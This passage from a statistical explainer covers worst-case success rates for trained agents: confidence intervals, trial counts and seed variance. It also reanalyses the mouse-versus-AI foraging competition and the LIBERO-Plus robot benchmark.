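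A simpler remedy is to use some trials to find the worst condition and fresh ones to score it. If all five true rates are 95%, a fresh set of 100 trials in the condition that scored lowest will average 95%. *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* describes a version that wastes less data. The tester divides the trials into several parts, uses other data to choose a worst condition for each part, scores that condition on the part's trials, and averages the scores. Scoring on separate trials removes the low bias that comes from picking the lowest score. However, the first batch may point to the wrong condition, and the fresh score then overestimates the true minimum on average.

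### How many trials are enough

A confidence interval gives a range of true success rates compatible with the results. The textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly for small tests and for scores near 100%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, gives the formula's margin as 19 points for ten trials at a success rate near 90%, which would put the upper limit at 109%. After ten successes in ten trials, the same formula gives a margin of zero.

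The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates the interval for ten trials. Nine successes give a range from 60% to 98%, and ten successes give a range from 72% to 100%. The next table shows how the interval narrows with more trials for an agent with an observed success rate of 80%.

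| Trials | 95% Wilson interval for a score of 80% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 500 | 76% to 83% |

*RoboLab* recommends at least 100 trials per task for claims about single tasks. Comparing two agents can take more trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a difference between 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be noise. By the standard formula, a tester needs about 356 trials per agent for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

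An agent that never fails in a test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is $q$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $q$ gives approximately $3/n$. After 100 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in less than about 3% of trials. The operator in the earlier example, who could accept one failure in a thousand, would need about 3,000 trials in the condition being tested, all without a failure.

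The lowest score across several conditions needs its own confidence interval. For the lower limit, the tester calculates a one-sided 95% lower limit for each condition and takes the lowest. This needs no correction for the number of conditions, because the result can be too high only if the limit for the truly worst condition is too high, which happens at most 5% of the time. The upper limit does need a correction, because the lowest of the upper limits can be wrong if any one of them is. With five conditions, each upper limit should have 99% confidence to keep the total risk at 5%. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) applies similar reasoning to a team that tests several policies and relies on the one with the best guarantee. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reports the lowest lower limit and the lowest upper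 limit beside the lowest observed accuracy, but doesn't correct the upper limit for the number of conditions.

Suppose the lowest of five scores is 92 successes in 100 trials. The limits are then about 86% and 96%. This range includes 95%, so the result is compatible with an agent that succeeds in 95% of trials in every condition.

All these formulas assume that the trials are independent and that the success rate stays the same. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, explain that testers can break these assumptions by running trials until enough have succeeded or by testing while the light changes at sunset. They advise testers to write down, before the first trial, the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting positions. Their method gives the tightest possible lower limit for a fixed number of trials, but it adds a random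 number to the count of successes, so two testers with identical results can report slightly different limits.

Trials can also be less informative than their number suggests. A robot that begins 100 trials from the same position provides evidence about that position. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) separates the two sources of uncertainty. If a tester runs $J$ trials from each of $K$ starting set-ups, the variance of the score is

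$$\frac{\sigma^2 + B/J}{K}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the set-ups differ in difficulty and $B$ is the average noise of a single trial. Take an agent with an average success rate of 80% and a standard deviation of 20 points between starting positions, so that $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ and $B = 0.12$. With 100 trials from 100 different positions, the score has a standard error of 4 points. With ten trials from each of ten positions, the standard error is 7.2 points, for the same amount of work.

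When a robot works through several jobs without a reset, the results may not be independent, since a part dropped in one job may block the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks of this kind, recommends treating the whole run as one observation or accounting for the dependence in the analysis.

### Repeating the training as well as the trials

More trials give a better estimate of how one trained agent performs, but not of how it would perform if its developers trained it again with a different random seed. The seed is a number that determines the network's initial settings and the order of the training examples. For agents that learn by trial and error, it also affects which experiences they have. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that models trained with different seeds could perform equally well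 on ordinary tests and differently on stress tests. Two agents that differ only in their seed may therefore score equally well in clear air but differently in fog.

Copies of the same robot policy can perform very differently. In *Visible Touch* (2026), three copies of one policy scored 73.5%, 84.5% and 90.5% on the same set of tasks. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes four copies of SmolVLA trained on the same 200 demonstrations. Their errors on demonstrations kept out of training differed by about 1%, but on a physical arm, they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of 10 trials.

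Small tests can exaggerate differences between seeds. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested the same trained models twice on a similar arm, and the two results differed by an average of two successes in ten. For an agent that succeeds half the time, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 1.8. Tests therefore need enough trials per seed to distinguish real differences from chance. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* found more variation between SmolVLA's seeds than chance would readily explain ($p = 0.04$), but not between the seeds of another policy, ACT ($p = 0.11$).

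The results of some training methods vary much less. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) reports averages between 77.2% and 80.0% for five copies of one model on LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues' benchmark of altered robot scenes. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), the standard deviation across five seeds was at most 0.7 points. However, both results are for averages over many tasks or altered scenes, where differences between seeds in one kind of scene can cancel out. The small spread is therefore weak evidence that the minimum is equally stable.

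Agents that learn by trial and error seem to need more repetitions. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, trained each method with 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks. With two seeds, the margin of error was about 90% of the average score. It fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, and improved little after that. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to score similarly, so the margin looked smaller with three seeds than with all 20.

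Rerunning a model with a different simulator seed is not the same as retraining it. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran each finished model three times with different simulator seeds and warns readers not to treat the resulting spread as a confidence interval. *PAVE* (2026) counts three trained copies with 100 trials each as a sample of three, because it ran the training method only three times.

Evaluators should calculate the MSR for each seed before averaging, and report the lowest value as well as the mean. Suppose an agent trained with one seed succeeds in 60% of foggy trials and 90% of dark ones, and a copy trained with another seed does the reverse. Averaging the copies first gives 75% in both conditions, and so an MSR of 75%. But each copy has an MSR of 60%, and an operator will install only one of them.

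If the claim concerns one finished agent that an operator is about to install, trials of that agent are enough. Developers need to repeat the training if they claim that their method produces robust agents, or if they plan to retrain the agent later. They may also train several copies and keep the best. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers kept the copy that did best when they added random errors to its movements, and found that this test correlated well with performance on a real robot. This is sensible, provided the selection doesn't use the held-out conditions and the report describes it.

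### What the minimum implies about untested conditions

Even a perfectly measured MSR covers only the conditions on the list. To extend it to a new condition, the tester needs an assumption about how the new one relates to the old ones. The simplest is exchangeability, which means that the order of the conditions carries no information: before the test, any of them is as likely as any other to be the hardest. If $k$ tested conditions and one future condition are exchangeable and there are no ties, each of the $k+1$ has the same chance of having the lowest success rate. The probability that the future condition falls below the tested minimum is therefore

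$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

For the three held-out conditions in the foraging competition, the chance that an agent scores below its tested minimum in one new condition is 25%. Clear air and fog don't count, because entrants could train in both. Reducing this chance to 5% requires 19 held-out conditions. The risk also grows with the number of new conditions the agent will meet. The chance that it scores below its minimum over $k$ tested conditions in at least one of $m$ future conditions is $m/(k+m)$, which is 50% for three tested and three future conditions.

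Running more trials per condition does not change these probabilities. With 500 trials per condition instead of 100, the tester knows the three success rates more accurately, but a fourth condition still has a 25% chance of being worse than all of them. *Physical AI* similarly advises that, for robots, extra sites or conditions may be worth more than extra training seeds when sites vary a lot. The calculation also doesn't show how much worse the new condition might be. If the first three scores are 95%, 94% and 93%, a worse fourth score could be 92% or 10%.

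Exchangeability is a strong assumption, and it often fails. Testers tend to choose conditions that are easy to simulate, and these may be milder than what the agent meets outdoors. The conditions may also differ in kind, as when all three tested conditions are forms of blur and the future one is fog. Developers may have seen the scores on the tested conditions and improved the agent on those, which makes a new condition more likely to be the worst. If a tester instead deliberately picks the harshest conditions, the remaining ones are mostly milder, and a new condition is less likely to be the worst.

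A tester can make the assumption true by choosing the test conditions at random. Suppose the operator lists 40 conditions that the agent might plausibly meet, and the tester draws ten of them at random. If an eleventh condition were drawn at random from the other 30, the agent would have at most a one in eleven chance of scoring lower on it than on the worst of the ten. This holds even if some conditions on the list resemble each other, because every condition is equally likely to be drawn. The bound doesn't apply to conditions missing from the list.

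### Searching for failures within a range

An automated search, like the one Liu and colleagues ran on lighting, concentrates its trials near the most harmful settings found so far. The tester first limits the range of settings so that the search can't make the task impossible. When almost every trial succeeds, success or failure alone gives the search little guidance, so it helps to record a finer measure, such as how close the agent came to the target.

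A worst-case search measures something different from a failure rate. Let $f(s)$ be the probability of failure at setting $s$. A failure rate averages $f(s)$ over the settings the agent will meet, each weighted by how often it occurs. A search is meant to find the largest value of $f(s)$, even if it occurs at a rare setting. Suppose an agent fails in 90% of trials within a narrow band of fog densities and never outside it, and the band accounts for 2% of foggy days. Its failure rate in fog is 1.8%, but a successful search would find the 90%. An operator who wants to know how often the agent will fail needs the failure rate, while the search result is more useful to a developer who wants to repair the weakness.

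Dividing the number of failures in a search by the number of trials is also a mistake. The program concentrates its trials where the agent is weak, so the ratio depends on the program and how long it ran. The tester can recover a failure rate only by knowing how likely the program was to try each setting and reweighting the results. The $3/n$ rule also does not apply when a search finds no failures, because the settings were not a random sample of those the agent will meet.

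Searching for the worst case exaggerates it for the same reason that taking the minimum score does. If an agent fails in 5% of trials at every setting and a program tries 500 settings ten times each, the worst setting will usually show three or four failures by chance. The tester should therefore run fresh trials at the worst setting found and report the failure rate from those trials.

A tester needs a mathematical proof to show that no failure exists anywhere in a range of conditions. Vincent and colleagues note that the available methods usually place strict limits on the policy and on the model of its surroundings, which rules them out for most agents that work from camera images.

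### What a worst-case score must report

Published scores often lack the details needed to interpret them. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, examined 113 studies of robot hands and found that 98 stated what counted as a success, but only 70 said how many trials a reported success rate was based on. A report of a worst-case score should include:

- the success rule, including the time limit
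- every condition with its severity, whether it was held out, and whether the average includes the clear condition
- the number of successes and trials in each condition, with any excluded trials and the reason for excluding them
- the number of different starting positions, and whether the tester fixed the number of trials in advance
- the name of the worst condition, an interval for the minimum, and the score in that condition on fresh trials
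- the score in clear conditions, so that readers can work out the retention and the absolute drop
- the number of training seeds, the MSR for each, and how the developers chose the copy they tested
- how the tester selected the conditions, and any reason to expect untested ones to be harder or easier
- for a search, the range of settings, the number of trials it used, and the result of fresh trials at the worst setting, reported separately from any failure rate

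## A foraging test taken by mice and by trained agents

Schneider and colleagues held their foraging competition at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Mice took the same test, so a reader could in principle compare an agent's lowest score in conditions absent from its training with a mouse's score in those conditions.

### How the mice and the agents took the test

A metal mount held each mouse's head still while the animal ran on a styrofoam ball, about 23 cm across, that floated on air. Sensors tracked the ball and moved the mouse through the landscape accordingly. Rolling the ball forwards or sideways moved the mouse in that direction, and spinning it turned the mouse. An agent controls the same three movements with its three output numbers. (The Mouse vs. AI training guide mentions only two numbers, but the winning network has three outputs, in line with the organisers'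 paper.)

Three screens showed the mouse 200° of the landscape from side to side. The agent's image was 155 pixels wide and covered only about 62°, based on the organisers' figure of about 0.4° per pixel. The target was a grey tripod shape about as bright as its surroundings. It appeared up to 30° to the left or right of straight ahead. At the full distance of 0.77 m, it measured 5.5° by 10°, or about 14 by 25 pixels. This was less than 3% of the agent's image, so the agent had to find a small, inconspicuous object before it could head for it.

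Mice and agents both began with nearby targets, which moved further away as the animal or agent improved. The mice received water as a reward. A mouse counted as an expert when it reached the target in 70% of a session's trials at the full distance, and 14 mice took an average of about 13 sessions to reach this level. An expert's session lasts about 20 minutes, so if earlier sessions were about as long, the average mouse trained for a little over four hours.

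Entrants trained their agents by trial and error in clear air, fog or a mixture of the two. The test used clear air, fog and three hidden perturbations, always with the target at the full distance. The organisers made the perturbations by adding clouds of particles or changing how the software draws the scene. According to the Mouse vs. AI guide, the mice trained only in clear air, so fog was new to them but not to agents that had trained in it.

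The organisers also supplied baseline agents for entrants to improve on. The agents' networks ranged from one layer to 18, and one network came from earlier research on predicting activity in mouse brains. Schneider and colleagues write that the baseline agents often failed under perturbations in which mice kept high success rates, but they give no figures for this.

### What the organisers report about the mice

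The mouse baseline comes from three expert mice over six sessions of about 210 trials each. Schneider and colleagues averaged the success rates within each condition. Their paper describes these averages but doesn't give the values, which are also missing from the competition's guides, the workshop programme and the group's conference abstract.

Those sources describe the results only in words. The competition's home page, Mouse vs. AI, reports a modest drop in success when the view deteriorates. The Mouse vs. AI workshop programme states that mice often outperform artificial agents in poor visibility. *Uncovering behavioral strategies* (Schneider, 2025), an abstract for the neuroscience conference COSYNE, compares mice with an agent that had a two-layer image network. The mice coped with the perturbations significantly better "in most cases", so the agent may have done as well or better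 in some. None of these sources establishes whether the winning agent in the later competition beat the mice.

The 70% criterion doesn't establish how well the mice did in their worst condition, because it is only the score a mouse needed to qualify in clear air. The organisers' description would fit a qualified mouse that scored 75% in clear air and 60% in its worst condition, far below the winning agent's reported minimum of 94%. It would also fit one that fell from 97% to 95%, just above the agent's minimum.

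The choice of sessions may also have made the clear-air rate somewhat higher than a typical day's. Schneider and colleagues kept only those brain-recording sessions in which the mouse met the expert criterion. If the baseline comes from the same sessions, it leaves out the days on which a mouse performed badly.

Even the missing averages would be imprecise. Six sessions of 210 trials total 1,260, or about 250 per condition if the organisers divided them evenly. A score of 80% from 250 trials has a Wilson interval from 75% to 84%. That interval applies only to these three mice. How well the score represents expert mice in general depends on how much mice differ, which is hard to estimate from three animals.

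### The winning entry

A team from the University of Science in Ho Chi Minh City won both tracks of the competition, one for robustness and one for predicting brain activity. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* describes the small network the team entered in the robustness track. The first layer slides 16 filters, each 8 by 8 pixels, across the image in steps of four pixels. The second layer applies 32 smaller filters to the result. Another layer condenses the output to 256 numbers, known as features, from which the network eventually computes the three movements.

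The team added normalisation and gating to this design. Before the first layer, normalisation subtracts the average pixel brightness seen in training from the image and divides the result by the standard deviation. Gating comes after the 256 features. For each feature, the network computes a new value and a "gate" between 0 and 1, then multiplies the two, so that it can weaken individual features.

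The team trained the basic network for 1.4 million steps, then added gating to the best saved copy and trained it for another 350,000 steps. The team used proximal policy optimisation, a trial-and-error method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

For comparison, the team tried several larger networks. Some were residual networks (ResNets), in which shortcuts carry information past groups of layers. Another had an LSTM, a component that retains information from earlier images.

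| Network | ASR | MSR | Score | Average of the other four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, gating and normalisation | 96.8% | 94% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| Two layers and gating | 95.6% | 88% | 91.8% | 97.5% |
| Two layers | 94.2% | 89% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
| Two layers and LSTM | 92.8% | 87% | 89.9% | 94.3% |
| Four-layer ResNet | 91.4% | 84% | 87.7% | 93.3% |
| 24-layer ResNet | 80.96% | 51% | 65.98% | 88.5% |
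| Four-layer ResNet with augmentation | 72.6% | 47% | 59.8% | 79.0% |

The last column does not come from the team. It follows from the organisers' definitions, if the ASR covers all five conditions. Five times the ASR gives the sum of the five success rates, and subtracting the lowest leaves the other four. For the 24-layer network this gives

$$\frac{5 \times 80.96 - 51}{4} = \frac{353.8}{4} = 88.45\%$$

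### What the two success rates measure

*Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* defines the rates differently. It expands MSR as "Modified Success Rate" and describes it as success across the held-out perturbations, and ASR as success in the standard training conditions. Schneider and colleagues define MSR as the minimum over all conditions and include the hidden perturbations in the average. The organisers did the official scoring, so their definitions should take priority. The team's paper also calls the target a sphere, which is another reason to prefer the organisers' account.

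The reported scores fit the organisers' version better. With 100 trials in each of five conditions, the lowest success rate must be a whole percentage and the average must be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points. The team reports scores for eight networks, including a second memory network not in the table above, and the scores for six of them fit both rules. If MSR were an average over three hidden perturbations, about two in three MSR values would end in a third or two thirds of a percentage point, but none does.

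The organisers give two figures for trials per condition, 100 and 500, and this pattern suggests that 100 is probably right. Seven of the team's eight minimums are whole percentages, whereas with 500 trials only about one in five would be, unless someone rounded them. The 24-layer network's ASR of 80.96% and the second memory network's ASR of 91.5% and MSR of 86.5% can't come from a single test with 100 trials per condition, though they could be averages of several tests.

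The choice of definition changes what the 24-layer result means. The team interprets the difference between 80.96% and 51% as a 30-point fall from familiar to unfamiliar conditions, and concludes that the network memorised its training scenes. Under the organisers' definitions, the network scored 51% in its worst condition and averaged about 88% in the other four, at least two of which were hidden perturbations. It may have had one serious weakness or two, since one of the other four scores could be as low as 53.8% if the remaining three were perfect. The worst condition could even be fog, which entrants could train on. The five separate scores would show which of these happened.

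### How much of the lead could be luck

With normalisation, the gated network's score rose from 91.8% to 95.4%. Both versions averaged 97.5% in their four better conditions, so the whole gain came from the worst one, where success rose from 88% to 94%. If each condition had 100 trials, that is a difference of six successes. The standard test for two proportions gives

$$z = \frac{0.94 - 0.88}{\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.09 \times \frac{2}{100}}} \approx 1.5$$

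which is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 500 trials per condition, the same percentages would give a $z$ of about 3.3, which is clear evidence of a difference. The number of trials therefore decides whether the team has shown that its final network is better in the worst condition than the version without normalisation.

The way the team chose its winner may add a little more luck. Entrants could test an agent themselves in clear air and fog, and the program in the Mouse vs. AI Linux guide runs 50 trials by default. An agent that succeeds in 45 of those has a Wilson interval from 79% to 96%. Teams depended on the organisers for scores on the hidden perturbations. An early Mouse vs. AI guide allowed three entries a week, with a score returned before the next one. If that limit stayed in force, a team could have received more than 40 scores between the start of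 the competition in mid-July and the deadline on 1 November.

The team's results for different networks probably came from repeated entries of this kind. If so, 95.4% is the highest of at least eight scores, and retesting the same agent would probably give a slightly lower score. With 100 trials per condition, the standard error of the combined score is about 1.5 points. The private test for the final ranking would avoid this problem, but *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* reports its 95.4% as a leaderboard score.

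### What normalisation and gating contributed

The team says normalisation helps because it should stop changes in overall brightness from affecting the network. But the method the team describes would not do this if the average and standard deviation stay fixed after training, and the competition's ban on training during evaluation suggests that they do.

Suppose the average brightness in training was 120 and the standard deviation was 40. A pixel with a brightness of 160 becomes $(160-120)/40 = 1$. If the light halves, the same pixel drops to 80 and becomes $-1$, so the network receives a very different input. If the agent instead recalculated the average and standard deviation for every image, both would also halve, to 60 and 20, and the pixel would again become $(80-60)/20 = 1$.

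Subtracting one fixed number and dividing by another also does nothing that the first layer couldn't do with different weights. If normalisation helped, it probably did so by improving training. An agent whose inputs are normalised this way could still be vulnerable to darkness, even though the team's explanation implies that it should be safe.

The evidence for gating is weaker still. Adding it to the plain two-layer network raised the average by 1.4 points and lowered the minimum by one point, for a gain of 0.2 points in the combined score. The team also reports an ablation study, in which developers remove one component at a time to measure its effect:

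| Version | ASR | MSR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 96.8% | 94% | 95.4% |
| Without normalisation | 95.6% | 88% | 91.8% |
| Without gating | 94.2% | 89% | 91.6% |
| Without either | 94.2% | 89% | 91.6% |

The last two rows are identical. If both are correct, normalisation alone changed neither the average nor the minimum. Gating alone added 0.2 points to the score, and the two together added 3.8. That would be a strong interaction, but the team describes the two contributions as roughly additive. More likely, one row repeats the other by mistake. Without a reliable result for normalisation alone, it is unclear whether the final network needs gating.

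The team added gating when it began another 350,000 steps of training, so any improvement could come from the extra training rather than the gating. A fairer comparison would use a network without gating that received the same additional training.

### Why augmentation may have failed

Augmentation had a much larger effect, and it hurt performance. The team added simulated rain, fog, darkness and random masks to the four-layer network's training images, and varied their brightness, contrast and saturation. The score fell from 87.7% to 59.8%, and the lowest success rate fell from 84% to 47%. Even with 100 trials per condition, a difference that large between two trained agents is very unlikely to be due to chance.

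The team suspects that the alterations looked unrealistic and misled the agent during training. The average over the other four conditions also fell, from 93.3% to 79.0%, which suggests that the agent may not have learned the basic task well. Random masks could contribute, since a mask can easily cover a 14-by-25-pixel target and leave the agent unable to tell which movement is right. Harder images can also require longer training. Saturation changes should be harmless because they don't affect a grey image.

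*Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* reports results only for the complete set of alterations on the four-layer network, so it does not show which alteration caused the damage or whether the small network would also have done worse. The result is a good reason to test this particular set before reusing it, but it is weak evidence against augmentation in general. In tests by Mintun and colleagues, augmentation helped classifiers when it resembled the corruption they were later tested on.

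### Whether simple networks are more robust

The team concludes that simple networks are more robust, and the scores do fall as the networks get larger. The winner has about 1.4 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts in training. The LSTM network has 2.5 million and scored 89.9%, the four-layer ResNet has 3 million and scored 87.7%, and the 24-layer ResNet has 8 million and scored 66.0%. According to the team, a small network can't memorise its training scenes, so it has to learn features that still work when the scene looks different.

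But the team's entry for the brain-activity track is a counterexample. It has 16 layers of filters and, according to *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, 17.8 million parameters. (The layers listed in the paper add up to only about 10 million, which is still more than the 24-layer network has.) Most saved copies of this network scored 89% to 91% for robustness, while the plain two-layer network scored 91.6%. With 100 trials per condition, the standard error of a score in that range is about two points, so the two networks don't clearly differ. Size alone therefore can't explain why the 24-layer network scored 66%.

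Poor training may be a better explanation. The team found that deep networks' results varied widely between training runs, and that some networks never learned the task. In the brain-activity track, it cut the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes at each update, to between a tenth and an eighteenth of the small network's rate for its large network, which it says was necessary for stable training. If it trained the 24-layer network at the higher rate, that could explain much of the failure. The network's average of 88% outside its worst condition, compared with 97.5% for the winner, also fits a network that never fully learned the task.

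The small network and the four-layer ResNet are closer, with lowest success rates of 89% and 84%. If each condition had 100 trials, they differ by five successes, and $z$ is only about 1.0. The winner is further ahead, but it also has normalisation, which may have improved its training.

A small network doesn't guarantee robustness either. The agent in Schneider's earlier comparison also had two layers of filters, and mice significantly outperformed it under most perturbations.

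On this task, a small network is enough to reach a high success rate in all five conditions, so developers have good reason to try one before building something larger. To test whether simplicity itself helps, they would need to find a suitable learning rate for each depth, normalise the images for every network, and train each network several times. They would also need to publish the success rate in each condition, because a deep network that does badly everywhere has a different problem from one that fails only under hidden perturbations.

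### Predicting activity in the mouse brain

The competition's second track measured neural alignment, or how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity for the same images. Schneider and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent that learns only to forage comes to process images the way a mouse does.

The researchers used mice genetically modified so that their brain cells glow when active. They recorded the cells through a small window in the skull while the mice performed the task. From the changes in brightness, they estimated when each cell fired and counted the firings in each tenth of a second. They paired each count with the image shown on the middle screen 60 milliseconds earlier, because signals take time to reach the brain's visual areas. Entrants received about three minutes of recordings for comparing their networks, but the rules did not allow them to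 train on this data. The hidden test used about 178 minutes of recordings from nine other sessions, with more than 50,000 cells in up to eight visual areas.

To score an agent, the organisers show its network the recorded video without letting the network learn from it. They reduce the activity of each layer to 50 numbers per image, so that a wide layer has no advantage over a narrow one. A linear regression then predicts the activity of each brain cell from those 50 numbers. The score for layer $l$ is the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity over $N$ cells, and the agent receives the score of its best layer:

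$$\rho^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{corr}\left(\hat n_i^{(l)}, n_i\right) \qquad\qquad \text{Score} = \max_l \rho^{(l)}$$

Here $n_i$ is the recorded activity of cell $i$ and $\hat n_i^{(l)}$ is the prediction from layer $l$. To qualify, an agent must also succeed in more than half of its foraging trials at the full distance.

The winning team entered nine copies of its large network, saved after different amounts of training, and one copy of the small network. Five of the ten results show the pattern:

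| Network | Training steps | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Large, best copy | 1,140,000 | 0.1517 |
| Large | 200,000 | 0.1507 |
| Large, another copy | 200,000 | 0.1470 |
| Large, lowest-scoring copy | 60,000 | 0.1467 |
| Small | 500,000 | 0.1451 |

The best large network is ahead of the small one by 0.0066. A correlation of 0.1517 for a single cell means that the prediction accounts for about 2.3% of the variation in its activity, and a correlation of 0.1451 means about 2.1%. (*Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* describes the score as $R^2$, the share of variation explained, which would make it about 15%. The organisers define the score as a correlation.)

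Copies of the large network differ from one another by amounts comparable to this gap. Two copies with the same amount of training, about 200,000 steps, differed by 0.0037, which is also the difference between the average of the nine large copies, 0.1488, and the small network's score. All nine scored higher than the small network, which is some evidence of a real advantage. But if the two designs were equally good and the ten scores were exchangeable, the small network would have a one in ten chance of scoring lowest.

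The scoring rule may also favour the large network. It scores each network by its best layer, and a network with more layers has more chances to include one that happens to match the recordings. Reducing every layer to 50 numbers doesn't remove this advantage.

Even a perfect model of the cells' response to images would score well below 1, because brain activity also depends on movement and attention, and the estimated firing times contain errors. The low scores therefore don't mean that the networks have almost nothing in common with a mouse's visual system. To check the estimated times, the organisers generated many possible firing records for each cell and kept only cells whose records had an average correlation above 0.4 with one another. They then chose one record at random for the test. At a correlation of exactly 0.4, a perfect prediction of what the records share would have a correlation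 of only $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$ with the chosen record. The highest achievable score may be lower still, and without an estimate of it, a reader can't tell how good 0.15 is.

The amount of training made little difference. The best copy had 19 times as many training steps as the lowest-scoring large copy, but its score was only 0.005 higher. The team identifies 200,000 steps as the best duration, even though the top score came after 1.14 million. The differences between copies are too small to establish a best duration. It is also unclear whether learning to forage improves alignment at all, since some of the correlation could come from the design of the network and the content of the images. Testing untrained copies of the networks would help show how much.

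The results are too close to support the team's claim that imitating the visual cortex takes a large network while robust foraging takes a small one. On the behavioural test, most copies of the large network scored about as well as the plain small one. On the neural test, a network with many times the parameters gained at most 0.0066. The small network in the neural track was trained for only 500,000 steps, compared with 1.75 million for the agent that scored 95.4%. The neural score of 0.1451 therefore comes from a different trained copy, and the alignment of the most robust agent could be higher or lower.

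## How robots and screen-operating agents perform under unseen visual change

Fei and colleagues built the LIBERO-Plus benchmark on 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows a written instruction, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. They varied seven kinds of feature, one at a time: the camera's viewpoint, the lighting, the background textures, sensor noise, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction and the layout of the objects. Only the first four are visual perturbations, because the others either change the movements the arm must make or leave the image unchanged.

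Tests in the camera family move the outside camera up to twice as far from the scene, shift it around the scene, or turn it by 2 to 10 degrees. The sensor noise family includes four kinds of blur and a fog filter. The researchers generated 2,000 test tasks for each family and tested ten VLAs, seven of which appear below. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Clear | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Average of the four | Retention in the worst |
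|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 61% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 60% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 75.8% | 70.7% | 78% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 63.3% | 17% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% | 57.2% | 18% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% | 42.2% | 5% |
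| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% | 12.5% | 1% |

A moved camera was the most harmful visual change for all ten models. Scores in the clear condition barely predicted this harm. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT differ by two points in the clear condition but by 55 points with a moved camera. The best model also depends on whether models are ranked by average or minimum score. OpenVLA-OFT has the best average, but π0-fast has the best minimum, even though it scores nearly 12 points lower than OpenVLA-OFT in the clear condition.

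The camera may matter so much partly because these models learn where things usually are. When Fei and colleagues kept the same scenes but changed the instruction to name a different object, success fell almost to zero. A model told to pick up the butter still picked up the alphabet soup from the original task. A policy that links fixed positions in the picture to fixed movements will miss when the camera moves, even though the correct movements have not changed.

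A camera on the robot's wrist helps a great deal when the outside camera is moved or blacked out. When researchers moved the outside camera, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 59.7% with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. Three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials when the researchers blacked out the outside camera, but almost never when they blacked out every camera.

LIBERO-Plus corrupts only the outside camera's image, but real fog or a power cut would also affect a wrist camera, so its noise scores are optimistic for robots that have one. Lee and colleagues tested SmolVLA under five corruptions and found that it succeeded in 54.0% of trials on average when only the outside image was corrupted, and 43.9% when both images were. Under Gaussian blur, success fell from 43.0% to 25.0%.

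Each family score is an average over mild and severe settings, so the worst setting must be at least as bad as that score and is probably much worse. Fog shares a single score with the four blurs, so the table gives no separate success rate for fog.

### Combined changes and later scores

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with two changes at once, using 2,000 trials for each single change and each pair. Let $s_0$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_A$ and $s_B$ the rates with one, and $s_{AB}$ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction has the same sign as $s_{AB}s_0 - s_A s_B$, so it is negative when

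$$\frac{s_{AB}}{s_0} < \frac{s_A}{s_0}\cdot\frac{s_B}{s_0}$$

The reported values are consistently negative, which means the model retains less of its success under both changes together than the two separate retentions would predict. For a moved camera and sensor noise, the retentions in the table are 61% and 79%, which would predict a success rate of about 47%. The true figure is probably lower. The worst result under any single change is therefore a poor guide to how a robot will perform when it faces two at once, such as a knocked camera in a dusty room.

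Most of the moved-camera tasks are solvable, however. The researchers trained another version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, and its success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. This specialist's score shows that the images contained enough information. It doesn't show robustness to unseen change, although the researchers describe the variations as unseen, because the training runs included moved cameras, new lighting, new textures and sensor noise at other settings. The camera angles in training differed from the test angles by 5 degrees. The training runs did not include new starting poses for the arm, and success with those poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Training on altered images helped this model, whereas the foraging agent did worse after augmentation.

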